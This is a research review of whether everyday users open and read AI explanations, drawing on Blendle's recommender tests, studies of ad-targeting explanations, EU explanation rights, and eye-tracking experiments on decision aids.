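# Do everyday users use AI explanations? The evidence, and the alternatives proposed

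## What are AI explanations, and what were they meant to do for everyday users?

Explainable AI is the field of research on making AI systems understandable to people. Its usual product is an explanation of why a system gave a particular output, or of how the system works in general. A bank might list its reasons for refusing a loan, and a video service might put a "Why am I seeing this?" button next to an advertisement. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, trace the idea to the expert systems of the 1980s and attribute its revival to deep learning, whose models even experts struggle to interpret.

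Researchers, companies and lawmakers now present explanations as the way for people to judge an AI system's output, correct its errors and contest decisions that harm them. Explanations can serve these purposes only if people use them, which is most in doubt for everyday users. These are people who use an AI system, or are subject to its decisions, without training in machine learning or expertise in the system's field. Many of them apparently never open or read the explanations they are given.

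### Who the early methods served

Developers want explanations so that they can repair a model. If an explanation shows that an image classifier responds to the background of a photograph instead of the object, they can retrain it. Domain experts, such as doctors and loan officers, use a model's output in their work and can check the explanation against their professional knowledge. Everyday users can neither retrain the model nor draw on that expertise, but they do know their own case. A borrower, for example, knows whether she paid late in March.

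The early methods mostly served developers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and listed eight uses of explanations that organisations had put into practice. Five served machine-learning engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people whose loans, insurance or reviews the models were assessing. The one counterfactual explanation on the list also went to engineers, although this kind suits a refused applicant particularly well, as the loan example below shows.

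The interviewees had reasons for holding back. The explanations often clashed with experts' understanding, sometimes because the model had picked up a correlation that wasn't causal. Some kinds took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could have leaked private data. These interviews are about seven years old, and most of the organisations using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network, so the counts are better evidence of where the methods came from than of what products offer today. But a workshop that the Partnership helped to organise reached the same conclusion. According to its report, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), developers were using explanations to debug models, and little of the research had reached end users or regulators.

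A method of explanation that suits one audience may be useless to another. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) give the example of a model that predicts flu, with an explanation listing sneezing and headache as the reasons. A developer learns from this that the model uses sensible inputs. A doctor already knows that these are flu symptoms, and Liao and colleagues doubt that the list adds much to a clinical tool. Ehsan and colleagues think the problem arises partly because developers tend to design explanations as if for people like themselves.

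### Four explanations of one refused loan

Ana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for €12,000. She earns €27,000 a year, owes €9,000 elsewhere, has two late payments on her record from the past year and has worked for the same employer for eight years. The bank's model estimates her chance of repaying at 71%. The bank lends only at 80% or above, so it refuses. It could explain the refusal in at least four ways, each answering a different question.

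| Kind of explanation | Ana's question | What she might read |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Why did I get this result? | Average applicant: 84%. Late payments: −9 points. Existing debt: −6. Income: −4. Eight years in one job: +6. Your score: 71%. |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed it? | If you had owed €4,000 instead of €9,000, your score would have been 80% and we would have lent. |
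| Similar past cases | What happened with people like me? | Of the 20 past borrowers most like you, 14 repaid and 6 did not. |
| General account | How does the system work? | It estimates your chance of repaying from payment record, debt, income and time in your job. Payment record counts most. We refuse below 80%. |

Feature importance lists which inputs pushed the output up or down, and by how much. The survey chapter *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) describes the two best-known ways of computing it. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Ana's application, runs the bank's model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the importances. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and each input's credit is an average of how much the score changes when it is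 added to each possible combination of the others. SHAP's credits add up to the difference between Ana's score and the average applicant's score: 84 − 9 − 6 − 4 + 6 = 71.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output, ideally the smallest such change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with people like Ana in mind. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The method appeals mainly because people can follow such an explanation without understanding how the model works.

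A counterfactual has limits, though. Several different changes might have changed the decision, and someone has to choose which ones to show. Ana cannot undo her late payments, so a counterfactual about her debt is more useful to her than one about her payment record, even though her record lowered her score more. A counterfactual also assumes that nothing else changes. If Ana moves to a better-paid job to raise her income, she no longer gets credit for eight years with one employer. And it describes the bank's current model, which the bank may have replaced by the time she applies again.

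The other two kinds of explanation are similar past cases and general accounts. Similar past cases let Ana reason by comparison, much as people do when they ask a neighbour how an application went. A general account covers every applicant at once. If the bank's model is a short list of rules, the bank can show the rules. If the model is too complex for that, developers can train a simpler one, such as a small decision tree, to imitate it, and show that instead. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* warns that such approximations leave out unusual cases and can misdescribe what the original model computes. LIME's explanations are also approximations. An everyday user has no way of noticing when an approximation has left something out or misdescribed the model.

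People also want to know things that none of the four rows covers. Liao and colleagues used interviews with twenty designers to compile a bank of questions that users ask about AI products. Besides "why" and "what if", it includes questions about how well the system performs, what data it was trained on and what its output is good for.

The bank must also decide where to put the explanation, whatever kind it is. It can print the reasons in the refusal letter, so that Ana sees them whether she wants them or not. Or it can offer an on-demand explanation, which appears only after the user clicks, taps or hovers. On-demand explanations keep the screen clear and spare people who have no question, but they add a step for everyone who has one. Much of the evidence about explanations depends on which version participants saw, and research reports do not always make this clear.

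### The purposes

Now suppose that the two late payments belong to another customer with the same name. Ana reads the feature importance list, sees that she lost nine points for late payments that aren't hers, and complains. With a clean record her score would be, say, 82%, and she would get the loan. The strongest case for explanations is that they can let a person with no technical training catch an error the developers could not have seen, because she knows something they do not. Whether they do depends on the kind of explanation. The counterfactual in the table describes the model accurately, but it would have led her to repay €5,000 for no reason.

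Catching errors is one of five purposes that advocates commonly claim for explanations. Another is understanding, which people may want for its own sake. A third is justified trust, which is trust that rises when the system is right and falls when it is wrong. Justified trust matters most when the user makes the final decision, such as when someone asks an app whether a mushroom is safe to eat. An explanation that raises trust whether or not the AI is right does harm there, because it encourages overreliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong. Lowering trust just as indiscriminately produces underreliance, which is rejecting the AI when it is right.

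The remaining two are control, meaning getting a different result next time, and contesting a decision already made. Wachter and colleagues made both central, arguing that explanations should help affected people understand a decision, challenge it or change the next one, and that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

At the time they also held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no binding right to an explanation. The law has since moved much closer to what they proposed. *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month, which an Austrian operator had refused after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to let them understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The court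 suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The newer consumer credit directive goes further for borrowers. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2023), a person whose credit assessment involves automated processing may ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review. If the lender turns them down, it must tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the decision. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Consumer Protection in Financial Services*, but Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that Spain had missed the date.

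The EU's AI Act adds a wider right. *Article 86*, as currently worded on the AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, unless other EU law already provides for them. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for classifying and governing such systems until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The right will therefore probably apply to few decisions before then.

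The credit directive in effect gives Ana a right to an on-demand explanation. The lender must tell her that the right exists, but she gets the explanation only if she asks.

### From available to acted on

An explanation must go through six stages of use before it can help Ana. The bank must make it available, and she must find it, open it, read it, understand it and act on it. She might act by complaining, paying down a debt or deciding, for good reasons, not to pursue the matter.

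The losses at these stages multiply. Imagine 1,000 refused applicants and some invented but unremarkable rates. The explanation is available to 80% of them, half of those notice the link, a quarter of those who notice it click, 60% of those who click read the text, half of the readers understand it and 40% of those who understand it do something as a result:

1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12

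Although no single stage looks disastrous, the explanation achieves its goal for only 12 of the 1,000 people it was meant for, or 1.2%. Making the explanation clear enough for every reader to understand would raise that number to 24, while getting everyone who noticed the link to click on it would raise it to 48. Most research on explanation methods has focused on what explanations contain, which can't help people who drop out before they see one.

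When the explanation is always on the screen, users don't have to find or open it. All 800 people have it in front of them, and only 7.5% need to read it to match the 60 readers of the on-demand version. This comparison slightly favors the always-shown version, because it assumes that people who happen to glance at an explanation understand it and act on it as often as people who went looking for it, which is probably not true.

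The same arithmetic explains why figures from different studies often seem to conflict. In the example, the same 60 people made up 60% of those who opened the explanation and 6% of all refused applicants. A company's click logs measure whether people open an explanation, eye-tracking experiments indicate whether they read it, and quizzes after laboratory tasks measure whether they understand it, usually among participants who were handed the explanation by the researchers. A low click rate in a product and a high quiz score in a laboratory can therefore both be right, but averaging them would be meaningless.

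The research leans heavily towards the later stages and towards opinion. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles containing 121 user studies and sorted the measures into six groups. Five consist of subjective judgements, such as how usable an explanation seemed, and the sixth covers whether and how people engaged with the explanation. Of the 85 articles that described their design, 42 tested static explanations, such as prepared text or screenshots, which gave participants nothing to open. Only one of the 46 purely quantitative experiments was a field experiment, in which people used the system for four days. Only 34 of the 121 studies reported how much their participants knew about AI, so for most of the studies, readers cannot tell whether the results concern everyday users.

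## How often do people open explanations in real products?

Few companies have published how often their users open an explanation. The fullest public figures date from 2017 and 2018 and come from Blendle, a Dutch news service that sold newspaper and magazine articles singly or by subscription. Every day, Blendle's recommender system selected and ranked articles for each user based on their reading habits and interests, and editors added a few must-reads that were the same for everyone. Researchers from Blendle and the University of Amsterdam asked users whether they wanted to know why they were seeing an article. They also added reasons to the live service and counted the users who looked at them.

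### What Blendle's users said

For *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (2017), ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues emailed a survey to 541 Blendle users and got 120 replies. They asked whether people would find it useful to get more information about why Blendle had chosen an article for them. Sixty-five said yes, 24 said somewhat, 26 said no and 5 didn't know. If "somewhat" counts as interest, 89 of the 120 (74%) wanted reasons.

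The share of all Blendle users who wanted reasons was probably lower than 74%. Only 22% of the people who got the email replied, and those who care about recommendations seem more likely to answer a survey about them. Subscribers made up about two thirds of the people invited but 86% of those who replied (103 of 120). In the extreme case where none of the 421 people who didn't reply wanted reasons, the share among everyone invited would be 16%. It was also easy to express interest, because the question didn't mention having to click or spend time reading.

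The team then showed sample reasons to all respondents, whether or not they had expressed interest. Most were a line of text on the card that introduced the article, such as "Because you like politics", and one was a bar chart. Respondents had no clear favorite format. They disagreed most about the bar chart, which some liked a good deal and others didn't.

### What they did

For the live test, ter Hoeve and colleagues randomly divided all of Blendle's users into two groups for 24 days. One group got a small "i" icon on each article card. When a user moved the pointer over it, a box popped up with a reason, such as "Because you seem to like longer articles". The other group got no reasons. Survey respondents had seen the reasons in plain view, but the researchers wanted to change the product's design as little as possible, so users in the live test had to hover over the icon to see them.

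A year later the team ran a second live test for 14 days, reported in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues, 2018). This time everyone in the comparison had reasons available. The two tests produced three figures for how often people opened the reasons, each with a different denominator.

| Test | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
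| 2017, 24 days | 9.8% | Users who opened at least one reason | All users who had the icon |
| 2017, 24 days | 1.08% | Users who opened a reason in the two minutes before opening that article | Users who opened an article |
| 2018, 14 days | About 3.5% | Reasons opened | Articles read |

The 9.8% figure uses the loosest definition of use, since it counts even a user who hovered over one icon on the first day and never did so again. About nine in ten users didn't look at any reasons in more than three weeks.

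The 1.08% covers only users who opened an article, and only reasons they saw shortly before reading, when a reason could have affected their choice. If 600 out of 1,000 users opened an article, only six or seven of them would have looked at its reason just beforehand.

The 3.5% is the number of reasons opened divided by the number of articles read, so it is not a share of users. Some of those reasons were for articles that people didn't go on to read. Converting the figure to a share of users would require knowing how much each person read, which Blendle did not disclose. If 1,000 users had read five articles each, 3.5% would mean 175 opened reasons. Users who opened any reasons opened about 1.8 on average, so the 175 would have come from about 97 people, or just under 10% of users. If they had read ten articles each, the share would be nearly 20%.

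Even users who opened at least one reason opened only 1.8 on average during Blendle's 2018 test, and many of them probably tried the icon once and didn't use it again. Blendle put 25 articles a day in each personal selection, so someone who visited every day of the test would have seen up to 350 recommendations.

All these figures count hovering, which is easier than clicking and can happen by accident, so they probably overstate how many people read a reason. Some of the reasons also had nothing to do with AI. In 2017 users most often opened the reason on the must-reads, which was that the editors considered the story one of the best of the day, regardless of the user's preferences. That reason may have got the most attention because the must-reads were at the top of the page.

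### More accurate reasons, same behaviour

The 2018 test also shows that the quality of an explanation matters little to users who haven't opened it. Blendle's original reasons were educated guesses. The software looked for something an article had in common with a user's reading history, such as length, and gave that as the reason, even if it had played no part in the ranking.

Ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues built a replacement called LISTEN, which gets its reasons from the ranking itself. It changes one feature of an article, such as whether the user follows the newspaper it came from, and ranks the whole list again. The more the order changes, the more important the feature is. LISTEN repeats this for each feature and turns the most important ones into sentences, leaving out any that pushed the article down the list. Because this took about 30 seconds per article on an ordinary laptop,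 the team trained a neural network that imitates LISTEN and takes about a millisecond.

Half of the users in the comparison got the old guesses and half got the new reasons. The number of reasons opened was 3.55% of the number of articles read in the first group and 3.51% in the second. Users who opened any reasons opened an average of 1.83 of the old kind and 1.72 of the new. None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither group read more than the other. Ter Hoeve and colleagues welcomed this result because they wanted to be sure that honest reasons would not put readers off. But the improvement in accuracy also didn't get more people to open the reasons. It could hardly have done so at first, because the icon looked the same for both kinds.

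About 12% of explanation openings came in the two minutes before the user opened an article, as one would expect from people deciding what to read. Another 11% came in the twenty minutes after the user opened one, perhaps because the user wondered why it had been shown. At least three quarters fit neither pattern. Some of these users may have read the explanation and decided against the article, which would be a good use of it. Others may have been curious about the icon or moved the pointer over it by mistake.

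The 2017 test included a group without reasons, so it could in principle show whether reasons changed what people read. Users who were offered reasons opened 0.33% more articles than users who weren't, a difference well within chance. ter Hoeve and colleagues attributed this to how few people looked at the reasons, and a rough calculation is consistent with that explanation. If seeing a reason made a person open 10% more articles, which would be a large effect, the group's average would have risen by only about 1%, because only 9.8% of the group saw one. The published test statistic implies a margin of error of a little over 2% in either direction, so the experiment would probably have missed even an effect that large. The test is good evidence that few people opened the reasons, but it tells us little about how reasons affect the people who read them.

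There was very likely a gap between what Blendle's users said and what they did, since they only had to move a pointer and nine in ten still didn't. But the 74% and 9.8% figures can't show how big it was. The 74% comes from a self-selected group answering a hypothetical question, and the 9.8% from everyone who had the icon. The researchers did not check whether the 89 people who expressed interest were among those who later hovered. The results also come from one icon on one news service, and the researchers thought a more prominent design might produce different results.

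### Wanting an explanation at the moment of use

Blendle's survey asked whether people would like explanations in general. Someone can say yes and still have no question about any article on the screen today. Two other studies asked about particular moments and got lower figures.

In *Are Explanations Always Important?* (2012), Bunt, Lount and Lauzon studied what they call low-cost intelligent systems, everyday tools whose mistakes do their users little harm. They interviewed 21 people and then had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks. The diarists wanted an explanation in 7% of their entries. In the interviews, people could make sense of some systems without an explanation, and they tended to expect that viewing one wouldn't be worth the effort.

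The 7% is a share of diary entries, so it doesn't mean that 7% of people want explanations. All 14 diarists could have wanted one occasionally, or one person could have accounted for most of the total. The systems are also at least 14 years old. Still, unlike Blendle's survey, the diary measured how often ordinary use of a product leaves a person with a question.

Lee, Logas and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, did the same for online advertising and found much more interest. Sixty people installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw over four weeks. Up to six times a day, the extension showed them an ad from the past two hours and the page it had appeared on, and asked, among other questions, whether they would like to know more about why the ad had targeted them. After removing duplicates, errors and each person's first three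 days, the researchers had answers about 4,251 ads. Participants wanted an explanation for 1,281 of them, or 30%.

The average participant wanted explanations for 33% of the ads, but the standard deviation was 29 percentage points, so some must have wanted almost none and others well over half. People were much more likely to want an explanation when an ad seemed unexpected or creepy.

The 30% is probably higher than the share of ads that make people curious as they browse. The extension had just drawn participants' attention to the ad, and the researchers told them to skip the questionnaire if they couldn't remember seeing it, which excluded ads that had made no impression. The researchers also presented every ad as targeted, although some were not. Participants earned 50 cents for each questionnaire, and saying yes took no more effort than saying no. Still, people had actually come across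 these ads, and most of the ads seem to have aroused no curiosity even under these favourable conditions.

The difference between 7% and 30% may come partly from the subject matter. Advertising involves personal data that people may not remember giving away, whereas a poor suggestion from a low-stakes system is easy to ignore. The method may also matter, because Lee and colleagues asked directly about one ad at a time. Two studies are too few to tell how much each contributes.

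In both studies, people wanted an explanation only some of the time. Someone who has a question about one ad in ten needs to open only one explanation in ten, so a low opening rate is a problem only if people have questions and still don't open the explanations. Neither Bunt and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured this, because they recorded whether people wanted explanations but not how often they opened them.

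### What a hidden button does

To open an on-demand explanation, a person has to want one, know where to find it and think it worth the effort. The shares of people who meet each condition multiply, like the stages in the loan example, so use stays low when few people know about the button, even if many want an explanation.

In 2018 few people seem to have known about the explanations attached to online ads. For *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Eslami, Krishna Kumaran and colleagues recruited 32 people from the San Francisco area, with jobs such as hair stylist, driver and mechanic, and had them look at the ads on their own phones and laptops. Five knew that ad explanations existed. The others had never seen one, or vaguely remembered an icon they had never clicked. Some of these people were curious about why they got particular ads, and eight were surprised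 to learn that advertisers would tell them.

Five out of 32 is 16%. Suppose that people want an explanation for 30% of ads, as in Lee and colleagues' study, and that 16% of them know where to find it:

100 ads × 0.30 × 0.16 = 4.8

At most about five ads in a hundred could then lead to an opened explanation, and fewer would if some people decided it wasn't worth a click. If demand doubled to 60%, the limit would still be under ten. If people wanted an explanation for every ad, it would be 16. This calculation combines two small studies from different years and assumes that curious people are no more likely than others to have discovered the button, which is probably wrong. Still, a low click rate is poor evidence that people don't care, because a company could get the same rate from indifferent users with an obvious button or from curious users with an obscure one.

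One way to separate the two is to tell people to look for the explanation, so that everyone has a reason to search and any failures must come from the design. A team led by Kevin Bryson did this with the advertising settings of American platforms. According to the University of Chicago, the researchers took hundreds of screenshots of the settings on 23 popular platforms, on phones and on the web, and had to repeat the work every few weeks because the interfaces changed so often. They then recruited 200 people who used one of eight apps and asked them to find the main page for ad settings, explore the controls over data from other companies, look at the interests that the platform had inferred about them, and find the explanation for a particular ad.

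Many participants couldn't find the main page, even though they were looking for it and already used the app. They also had hundreds of questions that the existing tools couldn't answer. The university doesn't say how many participants failed to find the page, so we can't take a failure rate from the study for the arithmetic above. But the study does provide evidence from a range of platforms that lack of awareness is only part of the difficulty. Someone may know that an explanation must exist, look for it and give up, or find it and still not get an answer.

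Moving the entry point can make a large difference. In *Less is Not More* (2023), Im, Wang and colleagues built a browser extension that added new routes to Facebook's ad settings, and tested them with 110 people using their own accounts. Facebook's normal route to an explanation starts with three dots in the corner of an ad, which open a menu containing "Why am I seeing this ad?". The researchers tried expanding this menu and adding a panel at the top of the feed. Some versions linked straight to specific settings, and others only to general settings pages.

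In the hardest task, participants had to find which advertisers were targeting them through tailored lists of people. The panel with direct links raised the share who succeeded from 22.7% to 63.6%. That is a rise from 5 people to 14 in groups of about 22, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The result also doesn't show how many people would use the panel without being asked. The task concerned settings, not explanations, although an explanation behind the same menus would presumably be just as hard to find.

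The panel was better than the expanded menu at getting people to the right place, but participants preferred controls inside the ads. Im and colleagues also found that some people who reached the right setting didn't understand what it did. A better button gets more people to open an explanation, but it can't help them after that.

### What the platforms publish

Blendle's figures are old and its audience was small. The large platforms could answer much of this question from their own logs, but the numbers they have released are hard to use. Google's *Updates on our work to improve user privacy in digital advertising* (2020) reported over 15 million interactions a day with "Why this ad", an icon that opens some of the reasons for an ad. The same icon lets people stop seeing an ad, so the total includes an unknown number of interactions from people who only wanted to remove the ad.

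The figure also comes without the number of ads shown, so we can't calculate a rate. For example, if Google showed 15 billion ads a day, 15 million interactions would mean one for every thousand ads. If it showed 150 billion, the rate would be one for every ten thousand. Neither rate would be surprising given what Eslami and colleagues found about awareness. We also couldn't tell from either rate how many people ever use the feature, because a few heavy users can produce many interactions.

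In 2021 Google reported that more than 30 million users a day were interacting with its "ads transparency and control menus". The earlier figure counted interactions with one feature, while this one counted people using a set of menus for both explanations and controls, so the increase doesn't show that interest in explanations had doubled.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, found that people made little use of privacy settings and controls, which are related tools, and that most kept the platform's defaults. On social media these settings were often several menus deep, so low use may again reflect indifference, the difficulty of reaching the settings, or both.

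No platform or regulator appears to have published usage figures for explanations from 2025 or 2026, although the platforms' long EU compliance reports might contain some. Research on ad explanations has shifted towards their content, partly because the law now requires explanations. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, platforms must give people meaningful information about why they are seeing an ad, "directly and easily accessible from the advertisement". A platform can comply by putting that information behind a button that is easy to reach.

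*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48,511 notices of this kind from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, which volunteers in Germany had collected with a browser extension. The Facebook notices went back to 2017, before the Act, but the researchers compared the platforms using only notices from September 2024 to March 2025, 3,500 from each. Facebook and Instagram gave fairly specific reasons. YouTube's reasons were mostly generic, and in controlled experiments they left out some of the criteria that the advertiser had used. Some notices on X contained only a message that the reason for the ad was not available, which gives users little reason to click again.

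The volunteers could read these notices, but the extension collected them whether or not anyone did. Outside researchers can therefore check the content of explanations on a very large scale without learning how many people opened them. To find that out, they would need the platforms' click logs and the number of people who saw the button.

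## Do people read an explanation that is already on the screen?

An explanation in plain view spares people the effort that Blendle's readers had to make, and it is harder to forget. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021), 30 computer-science researchers used a system that recommended research papers. A sidebar, open from the start, listed the terms that influenced the recommendations overall. A button under each paper revealed the terms behind that recommendation. Nine people said they had forgotten or rarely used the explanations behind the button, and only one said so about the sidebar. This gap may not be due to visibility alone, because the sidebar had different content, and Radensky and colleagues thought a flaw in their interface might explain part of the gap.

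Many people seem to glance at an explanation on the screen, but few seem to read it closely, at least when they see no reason to doubt the AI. The most direct evidence on this comes from an experiment designed to study something else.

### The drop-out experiment

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study how the design of a decision aid affects trust, and they assumed that participants would read the explanations. They analysed data from 283 people they recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. None had a job that made them an expert in student support, though 108 were students.

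Each participant saw the records of 15 students from Portuguese universities, including grades, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. The stated purpose was to direct extra help to those at risk. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. Participants got no feedback on their answers during the task.

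Seventy-two people saw only the AI's prediction. Another 74 also saw items in the student's record highlighted in green if they had pushed the prediction up, or red if they had pushed it down. Sixty-three got the same kind of feature importance as a bar chart, and 74 got it as text.

Because participants answered twice, Spillner and colleagues could separate the time people spent on their own judgement from the time they took once the AI's prediction was on the screen. The second period lasted less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases, with a median of 5.9 seconds. Both figures seem to cover all four groups, including the one that saw no explanation, so they probably overstate how often people rushed through an explanation. People took longer when there was more to look at. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times with the bar chart and 4 times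 with the text.

Even so, most people in the text group probably didn't read all of it. A sample text is about 270 words long, which takes more than a minute to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The average time across all groups was 13.2 seconds, so even someone who took twice that long would have read less than half of it. Five seconds is enough for about 20 words. Someone who read only the opening of the sample would still have got the gist, because it gives the prediction and the two main reasons for it, the student's academic performance and finances.

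### What the hidden instruction caught

In the bar-chart and text groups, the researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that went against both the student's record and the AI's prediction. Anyone who did so had presumably read the instruction. Of the 137 people who had passed an ordinary attention question in the final questionnaire, 13% (about 18) chose that answer.

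The test covered only one explanation out of 15, from the easiest case in the set, so it can't show that nearly nine in ten people ignore explanations. Every participant had already picked the right answer, and the AI agreed with all of them, so they had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well and that the test was a poor measure of whether people took the task seriously. Some participants may also have read the instruction and ignored it, since it told them to give an answer they believed was wrong.

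These problems all make the figure too low. When the AI agreed with people's first answer, they abandoned that answer only 0.68% of the time, so almost everyone who passed the test must have done so because of the instruction. The 13% is therefore better understood as the minimum share of people who closely read an explanation they didn't need. Even in this unpromising case, that is more than the 7.5% an always-visible explanation needed to be worthwhile in the invented loan example, so keeping explanations visible may be worthwhile even if most people skim them.

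People may read more when the AI disagrees with them. Participants took 54% as long to give a final answer when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people are less interested in the AI's reasons when it confirms what they already think. That is plausible, but the timings are weak evidence for it. The researchers found no sign that this time difference varied between the four versions, one of which had no explanation. Confirming an answer is quicker than reconsidering it, and that alone could account for much of the difference.

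### Quick answers and persuasive text

The people who moved on quickly don't seem to have been careless. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on the harder cases. The online participants also did about as well as people the researchers had tested in person, who got a little under 70% right.

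Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first answers to 72.3% on their final ones. These figures again include the group that saw no explanations, so they don't show that the explanations helped. The AI's predictions alone could have produced the whole improvement, since someone who copied them every time would have scored 73.3%.

The text and bar-chart explanations seemed to make the AI more persuasive. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer 42.9% of the time overall. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart, while highlighting made no clear difference. Both estimates are very rough, with a plausible range of about 2 to 22 for the text. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round of the study, which used a different AI of the same accuracy, so the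 format may not be the only reason they switched more often.

The text was especially persuasive for people who said they had no experience with AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they followed it in 73.3% of cases where it was wrong and 76.7% where it was right. For inexperienced people across all four versions, the figures were 40.2% and 51.0%. The text apparently made them much more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging when they should, which risks overreliance. People with AI experience who saw the text followed the AI in 36.9% of cases when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right.

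Spillner and colleagues reported these subgroup percentages only as a description, without testing the differences between them. We also can't tell from the percentages whether the text persuaded people by its content or merely by looking thorough. ChatGPT wrote the texts from the feature importance values, but the sample text speculates well beyond those values. For example, it suggests that the state of the economy might have helped the student find part-time work. A careful reader might have trusted the AI less after reading that.

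### Students who read for longer

People can spend much longer on an explanation than they did in the drop-out experiment. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) studied a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable in which no two classes clash. The program gives students a hint when they use its tools in the same way as earlier students who learned little. One such hint is that they are using the reset button too much.

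Students in this study saw an explanation only if they clicked a button marked "Why am I delivered this hint?" The button opened a window with up to six pages, and an eye tracker recorded how long the student looked at them. Of the 30 students who received hints and had access to explanations, 24 opened at least one. Those 24 opened the explanation for about three quarters of their hints and looked at it for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint received, with individual averages from 0.65 to 140 seconds. The overall average is about 31 seconds if the six students who never opened an explanation count as zeros. Three of the six said the hint was already clear enough, and the other three hadn't wanted the hint.

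The setting favoured reading. The students received only 2.6 hints on average, so the explanations were less likely to become tedious than they would be over 15 predictions. The hints were about the students' own behaviour. The explanations described an algorithm, and the students had studied computer science. The researchers had also shown the students where the button was. Conati and colleagues warn that less technical students might react very differently.

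Reading the explanations didn't clearly help students learn. The 24 students who opened explanations trusted the hints more, and found them more helpful, than 17 students who received hints without explanations. But those who opened explanations made 49% of the possible improvement on a test, against 45% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also left out the six students who were offered explanations but opened none, which may have skewed it towards people who already liked the system.

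### When attention moves and decisions don't

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that were short and always visible. The prototype proposed six changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Sixteen hospital staff accepted or declined each proposal while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each person used one version without explanations and another with a few words of explanation under each proposal, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

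When explanations were shown, people spent a median of 23.7% of their looking time on the proposals and their explanations, up from 18.8% without them, and 63.5% on the shift plan, down from 71.2%. But they accepted almost the same number of proposals, an average of 4.50 out of six compared with 4.44, and were no more confident in their decisions.

Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations replaced some independent checking and served mainly as reassurance. That would be worrying, since a bad proposal would show up in the plan. But the added text may simply have given people more to look at in one part of the screen, so the shares for the other parts had to shrink. The acceptance figures don't settle the matter, because the researchers counted how many proposals people accepted, not whether they were right to accept them. A planner could accept four proposals in each version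 and choose better ones in one of them. With 16 people, the study could also have missed a modest change.

Three of the 16 participants missed the explanations entirely, although these were directly under the proposals they were judging. Most participants were not everyday users: twelve were ward managers or their deputies, who rated their experience of scheduling at 4.8 out of 5 on average. They could compare a proposal with what they knew about running a ward. Someone without that knowledge might rely more on the explanation, or find it meaningless and skip it.

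An explanation doesn't have to draw people away from the evidence. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and gave them an AI's answer. Half of them could open a card with instructions on which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for there. When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card looked back and forth between its answer and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 for people without it. They also spent nearly a second longer looking at the X-ray.

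The nurse planners' explanations gave a reason for the advice, whereas the cards showed people where to check it. That may be why attention moved in opposite directions, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Both studies tested professionally trained people, who knew what to look for once they looked in the right place.

### What the measurements can show

These studies measured attention in different ways, and each way misses something.

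| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and hovers | Someone opened the explanation | Whether they read it or opened it by accident |
| Viewing time | The most time they could have spent reading | How much of it they spent thinking, answering or looking elsewhere |
| Gaze | Where they looked and for how long | Whether they understood or believed what they saw |
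| Hidden instruction | Someone read a particular passage and obeyed it | Whether the others skimmed it, skipped it or refused to obey |

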